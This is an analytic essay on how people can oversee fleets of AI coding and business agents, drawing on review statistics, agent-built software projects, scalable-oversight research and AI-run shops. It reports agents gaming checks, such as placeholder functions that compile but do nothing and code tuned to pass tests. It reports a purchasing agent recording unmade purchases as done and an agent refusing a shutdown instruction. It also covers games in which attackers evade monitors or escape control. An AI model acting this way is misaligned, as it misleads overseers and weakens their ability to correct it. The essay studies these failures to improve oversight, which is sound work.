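This company was unusually keen on AI tools and gave its engineers access without spending limits, but reviewers elsewhere are under similar pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, a rate that has not changed since early 2024. For "fleet operators", contributors with strong evidence of automation, the rate fell below 30 per cent.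 The same group's rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so much of the gap predates them. At Anthropic, human code review had become the bottleneck by June 2026, according to The Decoder.

Studies of open-source projects disagree about how closely people read AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people write with AI help are closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four out of five agents attract more comments than human ones but are merged faster. In He and colleagues' data, AI-written pull requests drew about 9 per cent more human comments than others of similar size by the same author. These findings can be compatible, because reviewers can pay more attention to each AI-written change they read while reading a smaller share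 of them.

### Thirty thousand agents

A single user may already face more permission prompts than anyone could read carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If it asked for permission every two minutes, a typical user would get 600 prompts a week and refuse 18 of them.

Approving every action is impractical for a large company. Suppose it has 30,000 agents running at once, each agent asks for permission every two minutes, and a person takes ten seconds to judge a request. One person can serve 12 agents, so the company needs 2,500 people on duty, working without a pause. Each would see six prompts a minute and reach 50 in under nine minutes. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in 20.

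If each agent instead stopped only once a day to ask a question that took two minutes to answer, about 42 people could keep up around the clock. But if a service that all the agents use broke down, thousands of questions could arrive at once, as happened with the robotaxis during the power cut.

### Approvals worth keeping

Prompts are worth keeping for actions that nobody can undo, because a refusal could be valuable. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and the share may differ for Claude Code. But if that share is roughly right, a person who now sees 1,000 prompts would see about eight if only irreversible actions needed approval.

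A person who gets eight prompts a week has time to look into each one. Showing fewer prompts is probably not enough by itself, since the testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Mitchell and colleagues suggest making people think before they approve, for instance by recording their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or by answering a question such as what assumption the approval rests on. Doing this 600 times a week would be intolerable, but doing it eight times would be reasonable.

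Users may also learn how an agent behaves by answering its prompts. Someone who reads its commands for a few weeks learns where it tends to go wrong, and can later use that to interrupt at the right moment or write sensible rules for an automated check. The higher interruption rate among experienced users fits this idea but does not test it, because new users started with prompts by default. A fair test would need a comparison group that began without them. If the idea is right, prompts are most useful to beginners and people working on unfamiliar projects, and less useful once the commands are routine.

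Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, since this would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its evidence on routine prompts supports it. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers are using. Reviewers need to know how those systems work to do this well, so Mitchell and colleagues want people who oversee agents to do the same work regularly without AI.

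## Software written by agents under tests and fixed rules

People who stop approving an agent's commands can still check the software it produces, and other programs can do most of that checking. The people write goals, tests and rules, and read little of the code. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes such a project at Anthropic in early 2026. Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) reports that the coding agent Codex wrote every line of an internal product at OpenAI. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner explains how he used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust.

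| | C compiler | OpenAI product | Bun in Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 100,000 lines | about 1 million lines | 535,496 lines of Zig to translate |
| **Time** | two weeks | five months | 11 days |
| **Agents** | 16 | not given | about 64 at the peak |
| **People** | one researcher | three engineers, later seven | one engineer |
| **Cost of running the model** | just under $20,000 | not given | about $165,000 |
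| **Main checks** | existing test suites, a reference compiler | style and structure rules, tests by Codex, reviewing agents | Bun's own tests, Rust's compiler, reviewing agents |

All three men work for the company that makes the agents they used, and the figures are their own.

### A compiler checked against another compiler

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini asked the agents to write a C compiler that worked like GCC, the standard free compiler, and could build the kernel of the Linux operating system. He specified a few features of the design and left the rest to them. No agent directed the others. Each ran in an endless loop, picked its own next task, and left a small text file to show the others which task it had taken.

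The main disturbances were the agents' own mistakes. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around them, because agents given a faulty test solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, and added tests when he saw a mistake recur. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks on every change.

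While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But the Linux kernel was a single test, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with the new compiler were fine. If it didn't, the script switched some of them back to GCC and tried again. In the configuration that the blog post *CCC vs GCC* (2026) used for a benchmark, the kernel has 2,844 C files, so halving the set of suspect files each time would find one bad file in at most 12 rounds. Ashby's search for an atom works the same way. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and these needed a further search, because 2,844 files form about four million pairs.

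The agents, the test suites and GCC together formed the regulator. Much of its variety came from people outside the project, including the thousands who have contributed to GCC since 1987. The agents could answer almost any question about what a piece of C should do by observing GCC's behaviour, without going through Carlini.

The agents also drew on the model's training. They had no internet access during the work, so whatever they knew of other compilers came from that training. Chris Lattner, who built the compiler Clang, argues in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) that Claude had learned from the code of GCC and LLVM, which includes Clang, and in effect translated large parts of both into Rust. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) searched elsewhere for some of the new compiler's comments and found no matches, but a translation could easily have different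 comments.

### Translating a program that already works

Bun was five years old when Sumner began the port in May 2026. Its tests are in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they can run unchanged against a version of Bun written in any language. On one Linux system, the test suite has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to turn common patterns in Bun's Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Agents also compiled a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers of one change found that it freed a block of memory while a library was still using it, even though the code had compiled without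 errors.

The first full translation did not run. Rust's compiler later reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. When they first ran the whole test suite on the company's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later the number was down to 23. Sumner merged the new version after every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

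He mostly corrected the process, leaving code fixes to the agents. Two minutes into the full translation, agents began issuing commands that hid or erased one another's unfinished work, so he had Claude add a ban on those commands to the instructions. Later, agents wrote long comments to justify dubious workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. One sentence from him could change the behaviour of dozens of agents, which is amplification in Ashby's sense.

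The old Zig program supplied most of the selection. If each line carried only 10 bits, the program would hold more than 5 million bits. A three-hour conversation at 10 bits per second carries about 108,000, or a fiftieth as much. Rust's compiler also contributed earlier human work, because its designers made it reject many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. But about 4 per cent of the new code is marked "unsafe", which allows operations the compiler cannot check.

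### Two programs that pass every test

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. Suppose program A follows this rule, and program B checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. Both programs pass a suite of 199 tests, one for each year from 1901 to 2099, because 2000 was a leap year under either rule. But they give different results for 2100.

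If agents only have to pass this suite, something else determines whether users get A or B. It may be the model's training, and a model trained on many correct calendar programs will probably write A. But the people who wrote the tests have not chosen A. Like the husband in Ashby's car example, they get whatever the other source selects.

A test for the year 2100 would rule out B. Program C would still pass, because it gives the right answer for every year, but it takes an hour or sends each question to a stranger's computer. Tests that check only the answers cannot distinguish C from A, however many there are, so they leave speed and secrecy unregulated.

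Agents can produce such programs without intending to deceive. When Sumner asked for every part of Bun to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing.

### What the tests missed

John Regehr's research group built Csmith and YARPGen, two programs that write random C programs to test compilers. The Claude compiler had passed 99 per cent of the tests in most of the suites that Carlini used, but someone reported that it mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. The report got Regehr (2026) interested in the compiler, and many of the faults he then found came from confusing signed and unsigned numbers. The same 32 bits can mean 4,294,967,295 or −1, and a compiler that mixes up the two produces a program that runs normally but gives wrong results.

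Human programmers make such mistakes too. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues found that every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. But Regehr does not think his group ever found such basic errors in GCC.

Lattner read the compiler's code and concluded that several choices aimed at passing tests rather than solving the general problem, so the compiler would not work well beyond its test suite. Regehr thought this could easily have been true. He had Codex repair each fault he found, and after 11 repairs, about 200,000 random programs from each generator revealed no more mistranslations. This is good evidence that the overfitting was shallow, at least for the kinds of C that his generators produce.

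A clean run of 200,000 such programs would have less than a 5 per cent chance if the true failure rate were above about 1 in 67,000. But the run can't reveal faults that only other programs would trigger. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) report that Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM when other methods found large numbers of them. A generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler.

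Other defects affect properties that ordinary output tests don't measure. *CCC vs GCC* describes using the new compiler to build the database program SQLite, which then answered every query correctly. But a benchmark took two hours and six minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds when SQLite was built using GCC with optimisations switched off. One query accounted for about 98 per cent of the longer time. The post attributes the slowdown to the compiler's poor use of the processor's fastest memory, which makes each step about four times slower, and says that this compounds over a billion steps. But a fixed slowdown per step doesn't compound, so it can't make a query 158,000 times slower. SQLite may instead have switched to a much slower search method because the compiler mistranslated some of its code, an error that the correct answers would have concealed.

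The slowdown depends heavily on the program. In Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, a program that simulates a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) ran 12 per cent faster when compiled with the Claude compiler than with unoptimised GCC, but 2.76 times slower than with optimised GCC.

The blog Shape of Code found that the compiler accepts many invalid programs, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole records as if they were numbers. It attributes this to training data made up of code that compiles. Tests that contain only valid programs would not have exposed the fault, because a compiler that never rejects anything passes them all. A free collection of tests for these rules exists, so someone could regulate this property with little effort. The blog also found that the code for a standard optimisation did not perform it. A test for this fault has to examine the compiler's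 output for signs of the optimisation, since the compiled program gives the same answers either way.

Opinions differ on how maintainable the compiler is. Shape of Code found its source surprisingly well organised, while Carlini rates it far below an expert's work. He also reports that fixes and new features frequently broke existing functionality, which is more direct evidence that the compiler is hard to maintain.

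The translation of Bun from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known faults that Bun's 60,624 tests missed. In one, the Zig code checked a condition and updated a list in the same statement. The equivalent Rust statement is included only in debugging builds, so the list was updated in the developers' debugging builds but not in the versions users received. In another, an agent left a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

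Sumner says that the team has fixed all 19, and that the new version also removes 128 bugs from the old one. This is a very good result for a change of about a million lines, though it counts only the faults people have found. Willison reported in July that the new version was already running inside Claude Code on what appeared to be millions of devices, though Bun had not yet made it a regular release. Passing the original tests did not establish that the new version was secure. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and addressed the findings.

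### Starting without a store of tests

The OpenAI team began in August 2025 with an empty repository and a few templates. It had no earlier version to copy and no existing tests. Codex wrote the tests along with the product, and people could review its changes but did not have to.

The engineers described tasks in prompts and turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria. They also required each area of the product to have six layers, from basic data types to the screens users see, with dependencies between layers running in only one direction. Six layers have 30 possible one-way links between them, and this rule forbids at least 15, which prevents many tangled dependencies before anyone has to deal with them. Codex wrote linters, programs that scan code for violations, to enforce the rules. The linters' error messages give the agent instructions for fixing each problem directly.

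These checks keep the code orderly, but the program can still do the wrong thing. As Codex produced more code, people's capacity to test the product became the bottleneck. The team responded by letting Codex run the application, operate its screens and read its logs. An engineer could then require the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex could measure whether it did. A property such as speed can be regulated this way, but only if someone first thinks to require it.

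Codex also copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, so bad ones spread unless someone corrected them. For a time the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote down the principles behind their corrections and had agents check regularly for violations. People could review most of the resulting fixes in under a minute.

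Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, and their complaints gave the agents information that no test contained. Lopopolo gives no count of defects, and he says nobody yet knows whether the code will stay coherent over years. His account is therefore good evidence that agents can build something useful without an inherited test suite, but weak evidence that they can build something reliable. The team also let changes through with few obstacles because mistakes were easy to correct. That is reasonable for an internal tool but would be reckless for software that moves customers' money.

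A new idea is harder to check, because nobody may yet know what a right answer looks like. Lattner argues that AI coding works best when success is easy to measure, and that people still need to decide what is worth building. The OpenAI team could at least ask users whether a feature helped, but a new kind of compiler might need years of use before anyone could judge its design.

### Whether agents can write the tests

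An agent that believes every fourth year is a leap year may write that rule into a program and then write a test that expects 2100 to be a leap year. The program passes the test because both contain the same mistake. Testing requires inputs and an independent way to recognise a wrong result, and agents can supply the inputs much more easily.

Agents can be excellent testers where an independent check exists. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis described using Codex and Claude to test ptxas, NVIDIA's program that produces machine code for its graphics chips. In three days the agents found 40 programs that ptxas mistranslated, and about 80 a week later, though several may share a cause. The engineer had expected a handful after a few weeks.

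The check can work without a person who knows each answer. YARPGen calculates what its random programs should print, while Csmith's users compare the results of two compilers. A crash can indicate a fault even when there is no expected result to compare against. Bun's team now feeds unusual inputs around the clock to its parsers, which read code and data files. The first 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes, which Claude wrote and people reviewed.

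A bad test can do damage because agents will try to satisfy it. One of the programs Regehr gave Codex contained undefined behaviour, code for which the C standard does not require any particular result, so two compilers can treat it differently without either being wrong. Codex went badly wrong trying to repair a fault that the program gave no evidence of. Regehr noticed and discarded its work, but he has spent years on this kind of testing, and a less experienced supervisor might have kept it.

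Reading a little of the code can reveal what the tests leave out. Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding* recommends that engineers choose three complex changes at random each week and study them closely. It also makes the common mistake of saying that people must match the variety of everything agents produce, but the advice is sound without that claim. An engineer who finds an inefficient design in code that passed every test can add a rule or test against it, which every later change must then satisfy.

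The OpenAI team merged an average of about 70 changes a week, so a weekly sample of three would cover about 4 per cent. If a flaw affects one change in ten, eight weeks of sampling would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one example. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is 21 per cent. Spot checks are therefore good for finding agents' bad habits, but they will usually miss a rare fault, even one that exposes customers' data.

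## AI systems that check other AI systems

Spot checks miss most rare faults because people can read only a small share of what agents produce. Another AI model can read all of it. Models already do much of the checking for Bun and Claude Code. AI models acting as regulators might supply the variety people lack, leaving people the much smaller job of setting goals. This could fail if the checker is too weak to see what a stronger model is doing, or if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks.

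### A few words at a time

Around 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was working out an early version of the idea, called iterated amplification. An overseer answers a hard question by splitting it up and passing the pieces to AI assistants. Developers train a new model to give the same answers directly, and copies of that model become the assistants for the next round.

In the simplest version, the overseer is a person who spends between 15 minutes and a day reading whatever the task requires. Christiano worried that a few of the things an overseer might read, such as a misleading argument or a threat, could turn the overseer against the system's purpose. That overseer could then pass the same text on to the others. Christiano therefore favoured low-bandwidth oversight, in which each overseer sees only inputs from a set small enough to vet. He guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible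 inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. These sizes correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, or roughly two and seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

Each overseer's input is kept small on purpose, whereas Ashby's general can't take in any more. A million overseers with 27 bits each could take in 27 million bits between them. But as with Ashby's machine with 50 dials, the work has to divide into parts that someone can judge separately, and much of it doesn't. Overseers who each see a few words of a text will translate it worse than one person who reads it all, because translators rely on knowledge they can't spell out as rules. And if an overseer has only 10⁸ possible inputs, a lookup table could replace the person. The scheme then depends on how well people can write out their reasoning in advance, and it loses much of their common sense about whole situations.

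Christiano's proposal is now mainly of historical interest, since today's AI checkers read far more than seven words at a time, which leaves them open to the attack he wanted to prevent. Claude Code's automated check has a mild form of his defence, because its input excludes the agent's own explanations.

### Chains of checkers

Nested oversight leaves the work undivided. A person checks a modestly capable model, which checks a somewhat stronger one. Once developers trust the stronger model, they use it to check the next. The person has to judge only the first model, so they handle very little information. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

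In one study, language models played four games, each with a checker and an attacker trying to get past it. In the first, a group tries to find a hidden saboteur by talking. In the second, a judge hears two debaters defend opposite answers to a question. In the third, a checker inspects programs for hidden faults. The fourth simulates a monitor trying to stop a company's AI from escaping, while another model narrates events and decides who won.

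Each model got two Elo scores, the kind chess players use, one for its play as checker and one for its play as attacker. If the checker's score is C and the attacker's is A, the checker wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − C)/400)).

A checker rated 400 Elo points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

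They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, then level off once the model plays perfectly. Results from a counting game fitted this pattern fairly well. In that game, two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then goes to 6, 11 and 16 always wins. If a checking task has a winning strategy like this and the checker knows it, the attacker's strength doesn't matter. None of the four oversight games is known to have such a strategy.

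In three of the games, though, the checkers gained more from general ability than the attackers did. The exception was the game with hidden faults, where stronger attackers did clearly better, mainly because weak models often failed to produce a fault that worked. Working faults from stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

### How many levels

A chain holds only if the checker wins at every level, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each level. More levels make each step smaller but add another place to fail. Suppose the final model is 800 points more able than the first trusted one, a point of general ability is worth a point in the game for both sides, and the checker has a 400-point advantage when the two are equally able. The formula then gives:

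| Levels | Attacker's lead at each level | Checker wins each level | Whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | −133 | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | −200 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | −240 | 79.9% | 32.6% |

Four levels are best and nearly quadruple the chance of success. But nesting helps only when checkers already have an advantage. Without the 400-point advantage, one level succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and two levels succeed even less often.

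Engels and colleagues used the lines they had fitted to the four games to predict how often the best chain would succeed at a general gap of 400 points. The figures were 51.7 per cent for the debate, 13.5 per cent for the hidden saboteur, 10.0 per cent for the hidden faults and 9.4 per cent for the simulated escape. The debate figure is barely above chance, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Wider gaps generally lowered the success rate. In the three games that favour able checkers, the best number of levels rose with the gap. With hidden faults, two levels were best over a middle range of gaps, and a single level was best when the gap was very large.

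These figures are predictions, and the one for hidden faults looks too pessimistic for the models tested. Even the strongest attackers won only slightly more often than they lost against the weakest checkers, so the estimate of 10 per cent appears to be extrapolated well beyond the data. The models were from the now-old generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and they attacked because they were prompted to. A model that had learned to deceive over long training might behave differently.

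The games also test the hardest case, in which the model being checked is trying to get past the checker. An agent that misreads an instruction, by contrast, isn't hiding anything. In the tester study, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the undisguised dangerous commands it was tested on.

If each generation of models requires a new chain of checkers, and one failure means losing control permanently, the chance of still being in control shrinks with every generation, even if each chain is likely to work. With a new generation every six months and a 10 per cent failure rate for each, that chance falls to half in about 3.3 years. With a 1 per cent failure rate, it takes about 34 years. Engels and colleagues give the formula for this half-life and note that people can lengthen it by taking the risk less often as well as by improving the checkers.

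Multiplying the chances assumes that each level succeeds or fails independently, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real levels may depend on one another. The assumption of independence also matters whenever someone adds a second checker.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10 per cent still get through and the second checker is useless. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

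p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 per cent of faults get through.

Adding more checkers of the same kind may not help. Suppose every copy of a model misses the same 5 per cent of all faults, and each copy also misses some of the others at random, for a total of 10 per cent. Two copies together miss about 5.3 per cent, and ten copies miss 5 per cent. In Ashby's inequality, V(R) is the number of different combinations of replies the checkers can give, so a checker that always repeats another's reply does not increase it.

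Wang and colleagues recall that the engineer Qian Xuesen set out to build reliable systems from unreliable components, and they regard language models as such components. The method works when the components fail on different occasions. They also want agents to monitor their own reasoning for loops, misplaced confidence and drift from the task. An agent may well notice that it keeps issuing the same command, but if it wrongly believes that every fourth year is a leap year, it will probably still believe this when it reviews its work.

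Anthropic's tester study provides a rough measurement of the mistakes that people and a model share. The testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the automated check blocked (14.6 per cent), but six of the 116 that it let through (5.2 per cent). If the mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. They probably caught fewer because some commands look harmless to both people and models. The correlation is weak, at about 0.09, but it matters because a second checker is useful only for the cases that the first one misses.

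Two AI models' mistakes may well overlap more than this, because the models often learn from much the same text, but the tester study can't show by how much. A company could measure the overlap between two of its own checkers by planting 1,000 known faults. If each checker misses 100 faults, and about ten of those are the same, their mistakes are roughly unrelated. If nearly all 100 are the same, the second checker catches almost nothing that the first misses. This test won't reveal a blind spot that the checkers share with the people who planted the faults.

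Without planted faults, it is easy to mistake a blind spot shared by two checkers for good work. If both find the same 90 faults, it looks as though there were only 90 to find, when there may have been 100.

### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic tested an AI manager in a small shop that it ran with Andon Labs in its San Francisco lunchroom. The shopkeeper, Claudius, was an agent built on Claude. It lost money in the first phase, partly because Anthropic's employees talked it into selling them things, especially tungsten cubes, at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, when Claudius got newer models, better tools and a manager called Seymour Cash. Seymour set sales targets, received reports and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently.

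After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. Seymour turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests but approved about eight times as many. This approval rate of 89 per cent is not far below the 93 per cent at which people approve Claude Code's permission prompts. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, largely replacing the discounts and giveaways, although both cost the shop the whole price of an item and a discount costs only part of it.

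The shop began to make money, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the manager, Seymour, and explains that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. For example, when one employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Seymour and Claudius also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic changed their instructions.

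Anthropic gives more of the credit to procedure. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before giving a quote. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. The inventory system always displayed what the shop had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. These changes gave Claudius information it had lacked, whereas Seymour mostly provided a second opinion from the same source. Another new agent, Clothius, made customised clothing and other merchandise, often at a decent profit. Anthropic thinks it helped that Clothius and Claudius had clearly separate jobs.

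Several things changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The disturbances also changed, because employees had begun to tire of haggling. Some tried other tricks, and one persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had been elected the shop's chief executive.

People still did much of the regulating. Claudius could not pay suppliers, so every purchase had to go through a human. Staff also stepped in when it agreed to something foolish, such as hiring a security guard at well below California's minimum wage. When Claudius withdrew that offer, it said that hiring would need approval from Seymour, the chief executive, whose record suggested that this would be a weak safeguard.

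### Shops with staff

Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses run by AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that in each business a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. Co-founder Lukas Petersson says the businesses have no human decision-makers, and he doubts that humans could run the vending machine much better. He has an interest in saying so, and the evidence from the newer businesses is mixed.

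According to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), an agent called Luna chooses a San Francisco shop's products and prices. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on another agent, Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Mona evidently lacked the baristas' knowledge of what was in the kitchen.

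About 25 journalists at Fortune tested a purchasing agent from Andon Labs before a conference. It refused to buy firearms and wasn't fooled by a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But when it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event. A manager who relied on its notes would have thought all was well. The agent also refused when a journalist told it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. A shop's agent should refuse that instruction from a customer. The important test is whether it would obey the same instruction from its owner, and Lichtenberg doesn't report such a test.

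### How much another level can add

Managers and sub-agents form a hierarchy, and cyberneticians have disagreed for decades about what a hierarchy can achieve. The optimistic view goes back to Arvid Aulin, whose *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Aulin-Ahmavaara, 1979) extended Ashby's theory of regulation to cover amplification and used the result to build a theory of social hierarchies. Under the law, as worded in *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Joslyn, 1993), the weaker the available regulators are on average, and the greater their uncertainty, the more hierarchy it takes to get the same result. But Aulin wrote that hierarchy can make up for a lack of ability only "to a certain extent".

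One simple way to make this testable is to suppose that each level can remove at most r bits of whatever variety the levels below leave behind. With n levels, Ashby's inequality becomes

V(E) ≥ V(D) − K − nr.

The depot's dispatcher needed 5 bits of response and had 3. A deputy who can handle the problems she can't supplies the missing 2 bits. One can test the law on a real system by adding a level and measuring whether the variety of outcomes falls. It will not fall if the new level only repeats what the old one does, and Seymour's r was zero on the onion contract.

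Extra levels of checking also do damage. Principia Cybernetica's *Control hierarchy* warns that passing signals through more levels is likely to add noise, corruption and delay, and recommends making a single level as good as possible before adding another. Suppose agents produce 10,000 pieces of work, 100 of them faulty. Each level of checking catches 70 per cent of the remaining faults but also spoils one sound piece in 1,000, and nobody repairs the spoiled pieces.

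| Levels | Faults left | Sound pieces spoiled | Total bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 32 |

The third level does more harm than good, unless a missed fault is much worse than a spoiled piece. As in the chains that Engels and colleagues studied, there is a best number of levels, and it may be small.

A higher level can also do a different job from the level below. In Principia Cybernetica's example, a sensor detects whether anyone is in the room and sets the thermostat higher if so. The sensor chooses the target, which takes only one bit, and doesn't check the thermostat's work. Seymour did both jobs, setting targets and ruling on individual requests. Aulin's law, as Joslyn words it, is about how much regulation a hierarchy can supply, so a goal-setter at the top benefits from that regulation without having to contribute much.

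### What has to pass through the top

Yaneer Bar-Yam, of the New England Complex Systems Institute, is much less hopeful about hierarchies. In *Complexity Rising*, he imagines an ideal hierarchy in which two workers can coordinate only through a shared boss, so whatever one part of the organisation needs to know about another has to go through the person above both. He concludes that the coordinated behaviour of the whole can be no more complex than that person. A Roman legion, for example, gave its commander's decisions enormous force but did not make them more complex.

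Shannon's measures can make this precise too. Let A and B be the actions of two departments that have nothing in common except what they get from their manager, M. Then

I(A;B) ≤ H(M).

The two departments' actions can share no more information than the manager's messages contain. If the manager is Ashby's general, who can dictate 360,000 bits a day, their actions can share at most that much each day. Each department may also do any amount of unrelated work. If an investigator found more coordination than the manager's messages could carry, the excess would have to come from another source.

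Bar-Yam acknowledges that coordination in real organisations never comes only from the hierarchy, because colleagues also talk to one another directly. He argues that these direct links have to replace the hierarchy once an organisation's collective behaviour becomes more complex than a person. His example is a city's food supply, which thousands of shops, restaurants and suppliers arrange among themselves every day with nobody in charge. The agents that wrote the C compiler also coordinated without a manager, so Carlini's bandwidth did not limit how well their pieces fitted together.

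Shared training also gives AI agents a source of coordination that human workers mostly lack. Two copies of the same model, given similar information, may make the same decision without exchanging a message. Their training never passed through the manager, so the inequality does not hold for them as written. This coordination may be useful when a thousand agents need to format their reports the same way, but it can also lead them all to make the same mistake at once.

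A lead agent, rather than a person, can coordinate the other agents, while a person above it sends one goal a day. The lead agent's capacity then limits how much can pass through it. That limit may be much higher than a human manager's, though the purchasing agent at Fortune reached its limit with about 25 customers.

### Matching the environment at every scale

Bar-Yam (2004), in *Multiscale variety in complex systems*, turned his argument into a generalisation of Ashby's law that takes account of how many parts have to act together. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, gave it a rigorous form. They pair each part of a system, xᵢ, with the conditions that this part has to answer, yᵢ, and count only conditions that need different responses. The system matches its environment if knowing the state of each part is enough to tell which condition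 it faces, or H(yᵢ|xᵢ) = 0 for every i. A complexity profile C(n) gives the amount of information in the system's behaviour at scale n, where larger scales involve more parts acting together. If system X matches environment Y, then

C_X(n) ≥ C_Y(n) at every scale n.

Like Ashby's law, this is necessary but not sufficient.

The profile also obeys a sum rule, which says that its values at all scales add up to the total information in the parts taken one at a time. Two switches that move independently have 2 bits of complexity at scale 1 and none at scale 2. If they always move together, they have 1 bit at each scale. The total is 2 bits either way, so the same parts can act together more only by acting separately less. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of two rooms with a thermostat each. If the rooms need heat at unrelated times, the thermostats must be able to act separately, and if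 the rooms always get cold together, the thermostats must switch on together.

Waymo's 70 remote workers could respond to cars individually, but the power cut required a single response for every car in the affected area, and at first nobody could give it. Adding workers would have increased the complexity of the response only at the scale of individual cars, which was the wrong scale. A company can have the same problem with a thousand AI checkers that each inspect one agent's work. They may catch nearly every local mistake and still miss that the agents together are overloading a supplier, because no single agent is doing anything wrong.

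Aulin and Bar-Yam can therefore both be right about the same organisation. Suppose 1,000 agents each face 100 bits a day of disturbances that can be corrected on the spot, and the company as a whole faces another 50 bits a day that need a coordinated response. AI checkers beside the agents can handle the 100,000 local bits, in as many levels as are useful, and one person can easily handle the other 50. If the disturbances that need coordination grow to a million bits a day, extra levels won't help a person who insists on handling them all, since even the general could send only 360,000. The company then has to let a lead agent coordinate, or let the agents deal with one another directly. The person can still choose the goals, but will see very little of how the agents work together.

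Designers face a similar choice about whether to let checkers communicate. Checkers that share information can spot a problem spread across many agents that none of them could see alone. But a checker that has read another's verdict is likely to lean towards it, so two checkers that together would have missed 1 per cent of faults may miss closer to 10 per cent. One way to keep some of the benefits of both sharing and independence is to have each checker record its verdict before seeing any others.

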